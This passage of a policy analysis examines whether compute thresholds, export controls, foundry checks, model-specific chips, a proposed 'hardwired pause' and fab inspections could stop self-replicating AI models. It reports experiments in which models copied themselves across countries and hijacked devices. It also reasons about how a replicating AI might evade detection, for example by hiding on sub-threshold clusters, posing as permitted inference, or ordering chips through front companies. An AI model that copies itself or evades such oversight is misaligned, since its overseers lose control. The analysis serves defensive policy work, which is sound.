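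Other limits on computing capacity are much higher. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop companies from China and certain other countries from training advanced models on rented chips abroad. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give such a company access to a total TPP of more than 12 million. That is about 758 H100s, or 47 times the MIRI limit. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes capping the computing that goes into an AI system's output at 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP a second. The per-second cap applies to running a model as well as training it, but reaching it takes about 100,000 H100s.

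### What fits below the limit

A cluster that is too slow to train a dangerous model can still have plenty of memory to run one. The table below assumes a cluster with as many of each chip as the MIRI limit allows, with a fifth of the memory reserved for use while the model runs and the rest filled with weights. The figures for AMD's MI325X, a TPP of 20,800 and 256 GB of memory, come from Introl.

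| Chips within the limit | Total memory | Largest model at 8 bits | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100 | 1,280 GB | 1.0 trillion parameters | 2.0 trillion |
| 16 H200 | 2,256 GB | 1.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| 12 MI325X | 3,072 GB | 2.5 trillion | 4.9 trillion |
| 47 RTX 4090 | 1,128 GB | 0.9 trillion | 1.8 trillion |

GLM-5.2 fits on each of these clusters at 8 bits, although passing data between 47 gaming cards would slow it down a lot. Sixteen H200s could run two copies at 8 bits, on six chips each, or five copies at 4 bits, on three chips each. They could instead run sixteen or more copies of the 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's experiment. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the size of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether stolen weights from either company would fit.

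Copying requires far less computation than these training limits. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If setting up a copy takes 200,000 tokens, near the top of the range implied by Anthropic's estimates for the TV boxes, a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 10¹⁶ operations, a millionth of the amount at which monitoring begins. Sixteen H100s could do that many operations in under a second, but the job would take far longer in practice because the model has to write its tokens one at a time and wait for downloads.

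The draft would also allow someone to improve a small model before it spreads. Further training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a run just below 10²² FLOP could train the 27-billion-parameter model on about 60 billion tokens of new text. Nobody would have to approve the run or be told about it, unless it broke the draft's separate rules on AI research.

An agreement with these numbers would therefore leave the best-known replicating models with legal, uninspected hosts in every country that signed it.

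### Lowering the line

Scher and colleagues mention that negotiators might have to lower the limit, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. This would make little difference to replication, because eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory and can still run GLM-5.2 at 8 bits.

A limit of one H100-equivalent would matter more. The draft already calls for governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above that amount. Scher and colleagues considered the stricter option of registering every such chip but decided against it, partly because they expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once inspectors have catalogued the large clusters. Registration would mainly affect companies, universities and cloud providers, since few individuals buy $30,000 processors. To cover single H100s, the rule would have to apply at one H100-equivalent as well as above it.

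Below that level, the rule begins to affect ordinary buyers. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model ran on an A100, which has a TPP of about 4,990 and counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a slightly higher TPP, so any limit on operations per second that covers the A100 also covers the 4090. The rule could exempt gaming cards by name, but it would then exempt hardware that can probably host the same model.

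The limit would have to be roughly 900 to 1,500 to cover the Mac Studio. Nvidia's RTX 4060, a common gaming card with 8 GB of memory, has a similar score of about 970, but it can't hold a 27-billion-parameter model even at 4 bits. The Mac can hold a model 27 times that size. Inspectors would therefore have to deal with a very large number of poor hosts for every good one they reached.

A test combining memory size and bandwidth would separate these machines better. A rule might cover any machine with at least 200 GB of memory that its processor can read at 500 GB a second. That would include the large Mac but exclude the RTX 4060 and desktops with large but slow memory. It would also include some ordinary servers not used for AI. It would still miss the single RTX 4090, which has only 24 GB, and lowering the threshold to 24 GB of fast memory would also cover the better gaming cards and many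 workstations and laptops.

Many current phones have enough memory for a 9-billion-parameter model at 4-bit precision. Models of that size have not replicated on their own in tests so far. If they learned to, a rule covering every possible host would have to include phones, and manufacturers sell more than a billion of those a year.

Enforcement work grows faster than the number of machines, because small installations are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A gaming card in a bedroom has no unusual power supply or cooling plant that inspectors could look for. Finding it would mean searching homes, keeping a register of owners or building controls into the card.

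Export controls have proved burdensome even though they mostly apply to companies that employ lawyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips. When the Bureau asked for comments, one commenter put the number of affected components, software items and other goods in the tens of millions. Another warned that smaller firms would either break the rule without knowing it or stop legal sales to be safe. The Bureau denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the chip calculation.

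Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it worked. Yet a fixed limit would come closer to covering those computers as chips get faster. Aguirre admits that his caps would apply to smaller and smaller clusters and eventually to single GPUs. Negotiators could raise the limit to exempt household machines, but those faster machines would also be better hosts for self-replicating AI. In a note to the same chapter, Aguirre suggests banning the development of self-replicating AI systems. This would avoid having to define high-end chips, but it would bind only developers and would not stop a copy already running outside human control.

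### The case for covering only the best hosts

An agreement can slow replication without covering every machine that could host a copy. Its supporters can argue that high-end chips run the most capable models and the most agents, so a copy confined to weaker machines would be less dangerous.

A good desktop isn't drastically slower than an H100 when it serves a single user, but operations per second become important when one copy serves many agents at once. A 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion operations per token, so an H100 at its full 16-bit speed could produce at most 18,000 tokens a second for all its agents together, and the Mac about 500. Actual speeds would be well below both figures, but the comparison suggests that one H100 could do the work of some 35 Macs. TPP is therefore a fairly good guide to how much work many agents could do on a machine, even though it is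 a poor guide to whether the machine can host a copy.

Hardware far below the threshold can be so weak that even large numbers of devices provide little computing power. The two million hijacked devices, for example, would together do the work of about 40 H100s. A replicating system limited to such devices would spread slowly and accomplish little, so forcing it off data-centre chips would help considerably even if thousands of copies survived elsewhere.

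This reply doesn't justify a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, because a cluster just below that limit could still host a copy very well. A copy on a cluster above the limit might also escape detection. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would look mainly for forbidden training, and Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. A copy that only answered requests could look like a permitted use of the chips.

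The reply is more convincing for a register that starts at one H100-equivalent, especially one with a memory test to cover machines like the large Mac. It would cover most of the hardware that can run a model the size of GLM-5.2 at a useful speed, and it would affect very few households. But it would not cover the A100s and gaming cards that can run a 27-billion-parameter model, so most potential hosts for models of that size would remain available.

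## Custom chips and the control of designs at the factory

The thresholds in the last section suit chips that are for sale. Nvidia publishes the speed and memory of an H100, so any official can work out its score. A company that orders custom chips for its own data centres may never sell them and doesn't have to publish their specifications.

An agreement that banned products by name, such as the H100 and H200, would therefore lead large buyers to design their own chips and have foundries make them. Many already do so without a ban. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Google announced its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in May 2016, investors put $1.5 billion into 45 AI-chip start-ups over 18 months. Alibaba, Amazon and eventually Microsoft also began designing their own chips. Plenty of demand could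 still shift to custom chips, since GPUs bring in about 80 per cent of the revenue from AI accelerators, according to an estimate cited in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by defining AI chips by function, as any specialized chip "designed primarily for AI computations", whether a GPU, a TPU or some other accelerator. They note that an annex would have to make the definition more precise. A definition like this can cover chips that nobody has designed yet, but someone still has to recognise them, and the best place to do that is the factory.

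### From a design to a finished chip

A custom chip begins as a description of its circuits in a language that resembles computer code. Engineers test the description in simulation and turn it into a layout, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire. They send the layout to a foundry as a file. The masks, which are stencils for printing the chip one layer at a time, are made from this file, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. Changing the circuit after this point means buying new masks.

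The foundry then prints the layers onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* lists the main processes as photolithography, etch and deposition. The foundry projects a pattern with light, cuts away material and adds new material, then repeats these steps for each layer. Printing all the layers usually takes about three months. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI chips, including any that turn out to be defective. A saw cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies, and the foundry or an outside firm tests them and mounts them in packages. Packaging is also difficult for most high-end AI chips, because the processor and its high-bandwidth memory have to share a base.

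A set of masks for an advanced process costs roughly $10 million to several tens of millions, according to industry estimates. Designing a large chip on the newest processes can cost hundreds of millions in total, mostly for engineers and design software. Google needs two to three years to design, fabricate and deploy an accelerator, according to Jouppi and colleagues. A ban on named GPUs would therefore work for a while against a buyer without a chip design of its own. It would hardly delay a company that already had a finished design and masks, which would only have to order more wafers.

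### How narrow a custom chip can be

Custom chips differ greatly in what they can run, which matters more for replication than who designed them. Google's TPUs are almost as flexible as GPUs. The basic layout of TPU v2, which Google deployed in 2017, has lasted through every training TPU since, although sceptics warned that an AI chip made for the models of its day would soon be out of date. The layout predates the publication of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, yet Transformers now make up 74 per cent of the work on Google's training TPUs.

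A chip like this needs no special clause in an agreement. Ironwood, the TPU of 2025, does 4,614 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 36,900, or 2.3 H100-equivalents. Six would stay below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft, and together they have about 1,240 GB of memory, enough to hold GLM-5.2 at 8 bits. The draft's definition covers TPUs, and it leaves the same gap for small clusters of them as it does for GPUs.

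Inference-only chips have a narrower use. Training includes a backward pass, which works back through the model to find how each weight should change, and inference doesn't need it. In a large training run, the chips also have to share their results before any can begin the next step, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. A designer can make a chip bad at training by leaving out the operations for the backward pass or by giving it slow links to other chips.

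A chip built for inference may still be able to train models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a developer who repurposed Amazon's Inferentia for training, and concludes that some other inference chips could be converted without much effort. To prevent this, future chips would have to be deliberately inefficient at training, which the paper rates as moderately feasible within one to four years. Some current designs may already be inefficient enough because they can perform operations only in a fixed order. The paper also predicts that people will work hard to overcome such limits. They could start with slow training methods that need no backward pass. They could also use inference chips for much of the reinforcement learning behind recent models, which spends much of its computing on ordinary inference to generate attempts for the trainer to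 score.

### A model built into silicon

The most specialized custom chips run only one model. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, built the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into the transistors of a chip called the HC1. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a single die of 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that a foundry can print, made on TSMC's 6-nanometre process. Because the weights do not have to move from memory to processor, the chip has no high-bandwidth memory and needs no advanced packaging. Each chip draws about 200 watts, and ten fit in an ordinary air-cooled server.

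Taalas claims its HC1 chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 on the same model. Nobody had published an independent test when AI Central wrote about the chip in early 2026. The claim is less surprising given that the HC1 doesn't have to read the model's weights from memory. A chip that read 4 GB of weights for every token would need a memory bandwidth of 68,000 GB a second to go that fast, about nine times Ironwood's. The HC1 stores most weights in only 3 bits, which makes the model's answers worse than they would be on a GPU.

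The HC1 avoids two of the bottlenecks that proposals for chip control rely on, memory and packaging. It may also score too low on TPP, the measure used in export controls, to be restricted. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations per token, so at the advertised 17,000 tokens a second the chip performs 272 trillion operations a second. That gives a TPP of about 2,200 if the operations are counted as 8-bit, or about 800 if they are counted as 3-bit. Both figures are below the score of a gaming card, though the chip's real TPP is higher if it can serve several users at once.

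Counting memory doesn't help either. Under a second test in MIRI's draft, a cluster also counts if its accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. On a strict reading, this would catch the clusters of H200s and MI325Xs in the last section's table, but not the sixteen H100s or the 47 gaming cards. The HC1 would fall well below the threshold because its weights are not stored in memory.

The chip is poorly suited to a replicating system, though. A copy of GLM-5.2 or Qwen3.6-27B can't run on it, and the model it contains, Llama 3.1 8B, is too weak to be much use. In Anthropic's test, Llama 3.1 8B couldn't have continued the spread without GLM-5.2. AI Central points out that a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B runs, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, so running the model doesn't require special hardware.

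The chip isn't completely fixed. A small on-chip memory can hold adapters, which are compact sets of extra numbers that modify a model's behaviour. Someone could train an adapter on an ordinary GPU and load it onto the chip, perhaps to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. But an adapter won't make an 8-billion-parameter model as capable as GLM-5.2.

The manufacturing method matters more, because a customer who supplied the weights of a dangerous model would get chips made to run exactly that model. To build in a different model, Taalas changes only two of roughly 100 metal layers, and it says it can ship cards about two months after receiving the weights. At the HC1's density, Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four countries, would need four dies. GLM-5.2 would need 93, each with its own version of the two layers, and AI Central considers spreading a model over many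 such chips a far harder engineering problem than any solved for the HC1. Inspectors would need to know which weights a factory was building into its chips, which they could not learn by counting transistors or operations.

### What a foundry can check

A foundry can ask who its customer is, what the chip is for, how powerful it will be and where it will end up. TSMC's dealings with Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, show that these checks can fail badly when the foundry relies on the customer's answers.

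American rules have kept Huawei from ordering advanced chips at TSMC since 2020. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, which had ordered them as its own products. Then TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found TSMC's dies inside Huawei's Ascend AI processors. In a 2026 letter to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, calls Sophgo a front company and says millions of dies reached Huawei. TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

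Outside researchers discovered the diversion in October 2024 by opening a finished product, long after the wafers had left the factory. TSMC had limited information. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and that even with the file it can be hard to tell how fast a chip will be. If another firm does the packaging, the foundry may not know what the final product contains. The Bureau had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But a customer could avoid suspicion by ordering a die just under that number and having it packaged elsewhere, and some chips with fewer transistors still exceeded the performance limits.

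The Bureau's foundry rule of January 2025 replaced reliance on suspicion with a presumption that any advanced logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a restricted AI chip until someone shows otherwise. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can establish the number of transistors together with the packaging firm. The presumption no longer applies if a trusted packager confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A die the size of the HC1 on a 6-nanometre process holds roughly 50 billion, judging by Nvidia's A100, which has 54 billion on a slightly larger die. The foundry rule would therefore probably flag a model-specific chip that the TPP formula misses.

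A chip can also be exempted based on the reputation of the company that designed or packaged it. The Bureau initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla, and 24 packaging and testing companies. Designers based in Taiwan or in countries that the US government considers low-risk can also qualify provisionally. The foundry must fill in a vetting form for these designers and report each quarter which chips it sold them and how many. The form includes questions about whether the customer is a legitimate business, whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

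The rule followed repeated evasion. According to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China, Chinese firms first bought through subsidiaries abroad, the Bureau then extended its licence requirement to those subsidiaries, and the remaining danger was companies secretly acting for Chinese firms. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that in 2026 the Bureau told exporters to look into a customer's ownership and control as well as its location.

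In mid-2026 the foundry rule was still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave provisional designers until 31 December to apply for approved status, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) lists the rule as in effect. Moolenaar nevertheless asked the Bureau in August to confirm this. He feared that foundries might conclude they no longer had to check, because the worldwide licence requirement behind the rule first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau had stopped enforcing in 2025. In November the Bureau replaced the worldwide requirement with narrower ones, so the statements from mid-2026 don't establish how much of the foundry rule still applies. Treaty negotiators would do well to give the treaty's factory checks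 their own legal basis.

An agreement to limit everyone's chips would also have to subject Google's orders to the same inspection as an unknown company's. The American rule is meant to keep chips from China, so it lets the big Western designers through with little checking, and those companies would turn to custom chips if an agreement restricted GPUs. Barnett and colleagues suggest inspections to verify that a fab makes no more than an agreed number of chips, and that new chips contain the required control mechanisms, built to specification. A treaty could also override the contracts that keep design files confidential. An inspector with access could then compare the masks with a registered design, which is much easier than working out what an unfamiliar design can do. Specialists would still have to examine each design once, before registering it.

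The check could be unusually direct for a model-specific chip, because the chip's layout contains the model's weights. Inspectors could compare these weights with those of the approved model, or run finished chips on test questions and see whether the answers match the approved model's.

### Could an AI system order its own chips?

A replicating system with money might set up a company and order chips to run on. A foundry's checks would not reveal that the customer was an AI. Foundries deal with many clients by email and file transfer, and design-service firms will turn a customer's idea into a layout. Sophgo apparently deceived TSMC for more than a year. It had the advantage of being a real chip company with real products, but an AI system could buy or borrow that advantage.

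Custom chips are poor value compared with rented GPUs, however. Taalas puts its spending on the HC1 at about $30 million, which is very little for a chip of that size. At the rental prices Palisade Research reported, the same money would rent 1,700 to 3,300 A100s for a year, each able to start running a 27-billion-parameter copy the same day. An order for a newly designed chip also takes years. During that time the company needs bank accounts, human signatories, a delivery address and a building with power, and the plan fails if an investigator becomes curious about any of them.

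Ordering custom chips would make sense for an AI system only if an agreement had already blocked the easier options of renting or hijacking hardware. Even then, the system would do better to work through an existing designer on an approved list, by deceiving or paying its staff. A government or company that wanted to run a forbidden model is a more likely customer than an AI acting alone, and the same checks apply to both. A service like the one Taalas describes, in which the customer sends weights and receives cards two months later, would make ordering custom chips easier because the customer would need no chip designers.

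### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired" pause, an international agreement centred on custom chips. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the proposal in an interview with Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make inference-only chips instead. People could keep using existing models, but for about ten years nobody could train better ones at scale. The older chips would stay under supervision until the new ones replaced them.

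A pause that only monitored training runs would let the supply of dangerous hardware keep growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains that the longer computing power increases while everyone complies, the sooner a country that secretly breaks the pause can catch up with the paused leaders, even if it starts equally far behind. Changing what the factories make removes that growing advantage.

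Fithian's case for enforcement depends on the scale of frontier training. He estimates that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. A cheat would have to hide an effort of that size while pretending to use the chips for something else. In an opinion article for Mint, Fithian and Holliday, writing with the economist Barry Eichengreen, concede that someone training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect. That concession doesn't undermine their case for a pause on frontier training, but replication is harder to detect than frontier training because a copy of an existing model needs only one chip, or ten, and no months of training.

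How much the proposal would hinder copying therefore depends on which kind of inference-only chip the factories make:

| Type of chip | Can it train a frontier model? | Can an unapproved model run on it? | Can an extra copy of an approved model run on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU or training TPU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inference-only, open to any model | Not practically | Yes | Yes |
| Inference-only, locked to approved models | Not practically | Only if someone breaks the lock | Yes |
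| Model-specific | No | No | Yes, of the model built in |

The second row is a problem because an inference-only chip that accepts any weights is an excellent host for a self-copying system, and the pause would have factories making such chips in quantity. If they are as cheap to run as their makers hope, the world could end the decade with more hardware able to run a copy than if it had kept making GPUs. A system that only copies itself doesn't need the backward pass, so removing it from the hardware wouldn't hinder the copying. The pause would still keep the system from training a better successor, which Holliday counts among the plan's benefits, but that danger is separate from self-replication.

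Holliday mentions that designers could set up the chips to run only models that have passed safety standards, and the Mint article gives model-specific chips as an example of what factories could still make. These restrictions are optional for a pause on training, but slowing self-replication depends on them. To enforce them, a chip might check a cryptographic signature on a model's weights before loading them. A stolen, altered or unapproved open-weight model would fail the check.

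Other features built in at the factory would help less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the states which make the most advanced chips could require limits on the speed of links between chips, and cryptographic approval by several parties before a training run can start. Slow links would hamper a model like GLM-5.2, which needs several chips working together, but not one that fits on a single chip. Approval for training runs wouldn't stop a copy from answering prompts. The paper also suggests secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that make models harder to steal. These are more relevant, since a model has to get its weights out of a company before it can install them elsewhere.

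### Cost, locks and approved models

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that model-specific chips have had little commercial appeal because models keep changing, but argue that a pause would make these chips more attractive by keeping the same models in use for years. Taalas claims a running cost of 0.75 cents per million tokens for its HC1 chip, against about two cents for comparable models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so users might save money. The losses would fall on people who train models for other purposes, such as weather forecasting or medicine. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest accommodating them with "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips openly. They also warn that the developers of the frozen models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrained them.

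It is harder to know whether the locks would hold. An owner would have years to try to break the lock on a chip, and one published method might unlock every chip of the same design. Somebody would also have to guard the keys that sign approved models, because a stolen key would let an unapproved model run on all of those chips. A model-specific chip avoids both problems because it has no lock. But businesses could use only the models that somebody had considered worth building into a chip, adjusted with small adapters, and many of them would lobby for programmable chips.

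Neither design protects against an approved model that starts copying itself, because the model could run on every matching chip without having to defeat any controls. According to Nautilus, the calls for a slower pace in September 2026 were prompted by alarm over incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents acted in ways their operators had not intended. Safety tests can miss such behaviour.

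A self-replicating agent could spread faster on model-specific chips than it does now. Every card already holds the weights, so a new copy needs only the agent program, its instructions and its notes. These take up a few megabytes, compared with 13 to 119 GB for a set of weights. This would avoid the large transfers that Jamieson O'Reilly expected to expose a replicator. If a capable model ran at the speed Taalas claims for Llama, it would write the 200,000 tokens needed to set up a new copy in about 12 seconds, though waiting for commands to finish would add time. The agent would still have to break into each machine.

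Correcting a flaw would also be slow. The maker of an ordinary model can retrain it and replace the file overnight. If the weights were built into the chip, operators would have to rely on an adapter or filters around the model until new cards arrived. Taalas estimates that this takes two months, and replacing millions of cards would take longer. A lock that required a new licence every few weeks would let authorities withdraw approval from a misbehaving model on every chip where the lock still worked. The HC1 has no such lock, and an agreement that favoured model-specific chips would have to require one.

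## Limiting the production of new chips

Locks built into chips and checks on custom designs work only if inspectors can monitor chip factories (fabs) and stop any that break the rules. The argument's third premise is that states can limit production this way. Any government can close a fab on its own territory, so the premise depends mainly on how many fabs can make a suitable chip and what else those fabs make.

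### From lithography to packaging

Fabs print the finest layers of an advanced chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, and the better ones, called immersion machines, shine it through a thin layer of water to sharpen it. Kwang and Lee confirm in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that the Dutch firm ASML is still the only maker of EUV machines. The German firm Zeiss supplies the mirrors for these machines, and the advocacy group PauseAI, in its list of bottlenecks, *Building the Pause Button*, doubts that anyone else could make them.

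An inspector could count every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in the world. ASML sells only a few dozen a year, at around $200 million or more each, and its engineers install and maintain them. Halting sales would stop fabs from expanding but wouldn't stop them from using the machines they have. To stop production on existing machines, ASML would have to withhold parts and service, or the fab's government would have to shut it down.

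The fab then makes the processor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in 2025. Most AI chips then came from TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably ran in only two or three plants. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also have EUV machines, and SMIC in China makes less advanced processors without them. According to Yeni Akit's *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung’un ardından üçüncü sırada* (2026), SMIC earned 5.4 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, behind TSMC and Samsung. The ranking leaves out Intel because it mostly makes its own products. SMIC's figure includes cheap chips made on old processes, so it doesn't measure the company's share of AI chips.

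Inspectors at a fab could count the wafers going in and the working dies coming out. Halting production would stop the supply of new processors, but the fab would still contain as much as three months' worth of half-finished wafers, which inspectors would have to store or destroy.

Three firms make high-bandwidth memory. *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) reports their revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026, as measured by the market researcher Counterpoint: 50 per cent for SK Hynix, 33 for Samsung and 18 for Micron (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15. The leader may soon change, but the same three firms still supply the market. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, while Micron is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

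Inspectors could check the fabs' records against sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An H100 uses five stacks of HBM, so a million stacks sold for H100s should yield 200,000 chips. If far fewer appeared, someone would have to account for the rest of the memory. Halting HBM production would end production of nearly all high-end AI chips once buyers had used up their stockpiles, wherever the processors were made. It would not affect gaming cards, which use a different kind of memory.

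Finally, a packaging plant mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC dominates this work, and no alternative matches its scale or yield. Packaging is the earliest stage at which an inspector can record the serial number of a complete AI chip. A halt would also take effect soonest at this stage, because packaging takes weeks while making a wafer takes months.

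PauseAI also lists silicon wafers and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print chips, as bottlenecks, and Japanese firms are strong in both. Inspectors could learn something from sales records, but halting supply would be far too broad a measure because nearly every chip needs these materials, including those in cars and hospital equipment.

### Article VI of the MIRI draft

Article VI of the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues sets out how states would monitor these stages. An international technical body would coordinate the work and follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to a declared data centre. A plant would have to stop making AI chips for as long as its output could not be tracked. The treaty's executive council could also cap yearly production at enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth, so that no country could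 stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

The draft treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Member states could normally trade AI chips with one another, but equipment sales would need the whole executive council's agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that an AI chip lasts only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for many years after its government has left the treaty. Sales of either to non-members would normally be refused. The draft would also control sales of advanced non-AI chips to non-members.

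Article VI may be much more useful against replication than the limit of 16 H100-equivalents on unmonitored clusters. Under it, all newly produced AI chips would be monitored until they are installed in declared clusters. On a literal reading, a university could keep eight old H100s in its own server room but couldn't buy eight new ones, so every new high-end host would be monitored. But under another article, governments would watch for buyers who combine their purchases, which seems to assume that small sales will continue. Negotiators would have to settle which reading applies, and the literal one is clearly better for preventing replication.

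A production cap counted in H100-equivalents would not account for memory, so manufacturers could stay within the cap and still supply chips that are better at hosting AI systems by switching from H100s to H200s.

Scher and colleagues compare the factory inspections with those under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors at the gate of a former missile plant could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes x-ray them. Scher and colleagues accept that chips are harder to inspect, since their function is difficult to tell from the outside. Chips are also much easier to carry. A standard wafer carrier, about the size of a large microwave oven, holds 25 wafers, or roughly 1,500 of the largest AI dies. Inspectors would have to work inside the fab, comparing its records with the number of wafers, masks and memory stacks that pass through.

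Scher and colleagues write that current AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because they have large amounts of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. These features distinguish an H100, but they work less well for other hardware that could host an AI, since gaming cards and the Mac Studio have no HBM and many phone chips now contain some circuits for AI arithmetic.

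### Secret factories

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, ask which parts of such an agreement would fail as a violation requires less computing. They recommend tracking new chips and refusing transfers outside the agreement. They also recommend halting production at any fab that inspectors can't track and normally refusing to send chipmaking equipment outside the agreement. If everything else failed, governments could halt production of new AI chips altogether, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider feasible because only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and suppliers are involved.

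They claim that no secret fab can make frontier AI chips today because the plant would be too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to stay true for the next few years. The claim is convincing for an EUV fab. PauseAI estimates that a modern fab costs $10 billion to $20 billion, and the owner would also need EUV machines from the only supplier, which knows all its customers.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also thinks states could track new production much more easily than chips already sold, as long as the supply chain stays concentrated. A new way of making AI chips without giant fabs would make production harder to track, but he considers this unlikely in the near term because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

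Koopmanschap and Barten expect fab controls to weaken. If less computing were enough to break the agreement, a smaller and simpler fab could supply it, and someone might manage to hide one. But they expect inspectors to lose track of hidden clusters first, because a fab would still be larger and easier to find than the computers it supplied.

Replication starts near the bottom of that scale, where one chip can be enough to run one copy. A secret fab that processed 1,000 wafers a month would be small, since a large commercial fab processes tens of thousands. If each wafer held 60 dies and 40 per cent of them worked, the secret fab would make 24,000 chips a month, or 288,000 a year. Each chip could run a copy of a 27-billion-parameter model if it had enough memory.

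Hiding such a plant would still be difficult. It would need clean rooms, very pure water, regular deliveries of unusual chemicals and several hundred trained people. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which would help against EUV fabs but less against fabs that use older technology. ASML alone has recently sold more than a hundred immersion DUV machines a year, Nikon makes them too, and many are already in fabs around the world.

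A secret fab would be of little use to an AI system that is only copying itself, because shops sell gaming cards that can probably run it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs and ordinary processors out of their analysis.

### China's domestic supply chain

China is the hardest test of the claim that a few firms control chip production, because it has spent years trying to build every stage at home. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it uses DUV machines and prints fine layers in several passes, which takes longer and tends to spoil more dies. According to Yeni Akit, SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI processors on N+2, a 7-nanometre-class process whose successor, N+3, is 5-nanometre-class.

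These labels are loose. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) puts N+3 in the 7-nanometre class after a teardown of a phone chip made with that process. The teardown showed that SMIC was fitting more transistors into the same area but remained well behind foreign rivals in efficiency. Kwang and Lee cite an assessment that phones with the Pro version of the chip performed about as well as a three-year-old Android flagship.

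Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes the number of Ascend processors they make or the yield (the share of dies that work). According to press reports in 2025, the yield was about 40 per cent and Huawei planned to make around 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026. Those figures are old and unconfirmed, and they may overstate what Chinese fabs can do, because some Ascend processors contain the TSMC dies that reached Huawei through Sophgo.

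Even a much smaller output would matter for replication. A 910C has 128 GB of memory, enough for a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, so 100,000 of them could run at least 100,000 copies. Chinese chips may be very good hosts for such copies even if they are too few and too slow to win a race to train the best model.

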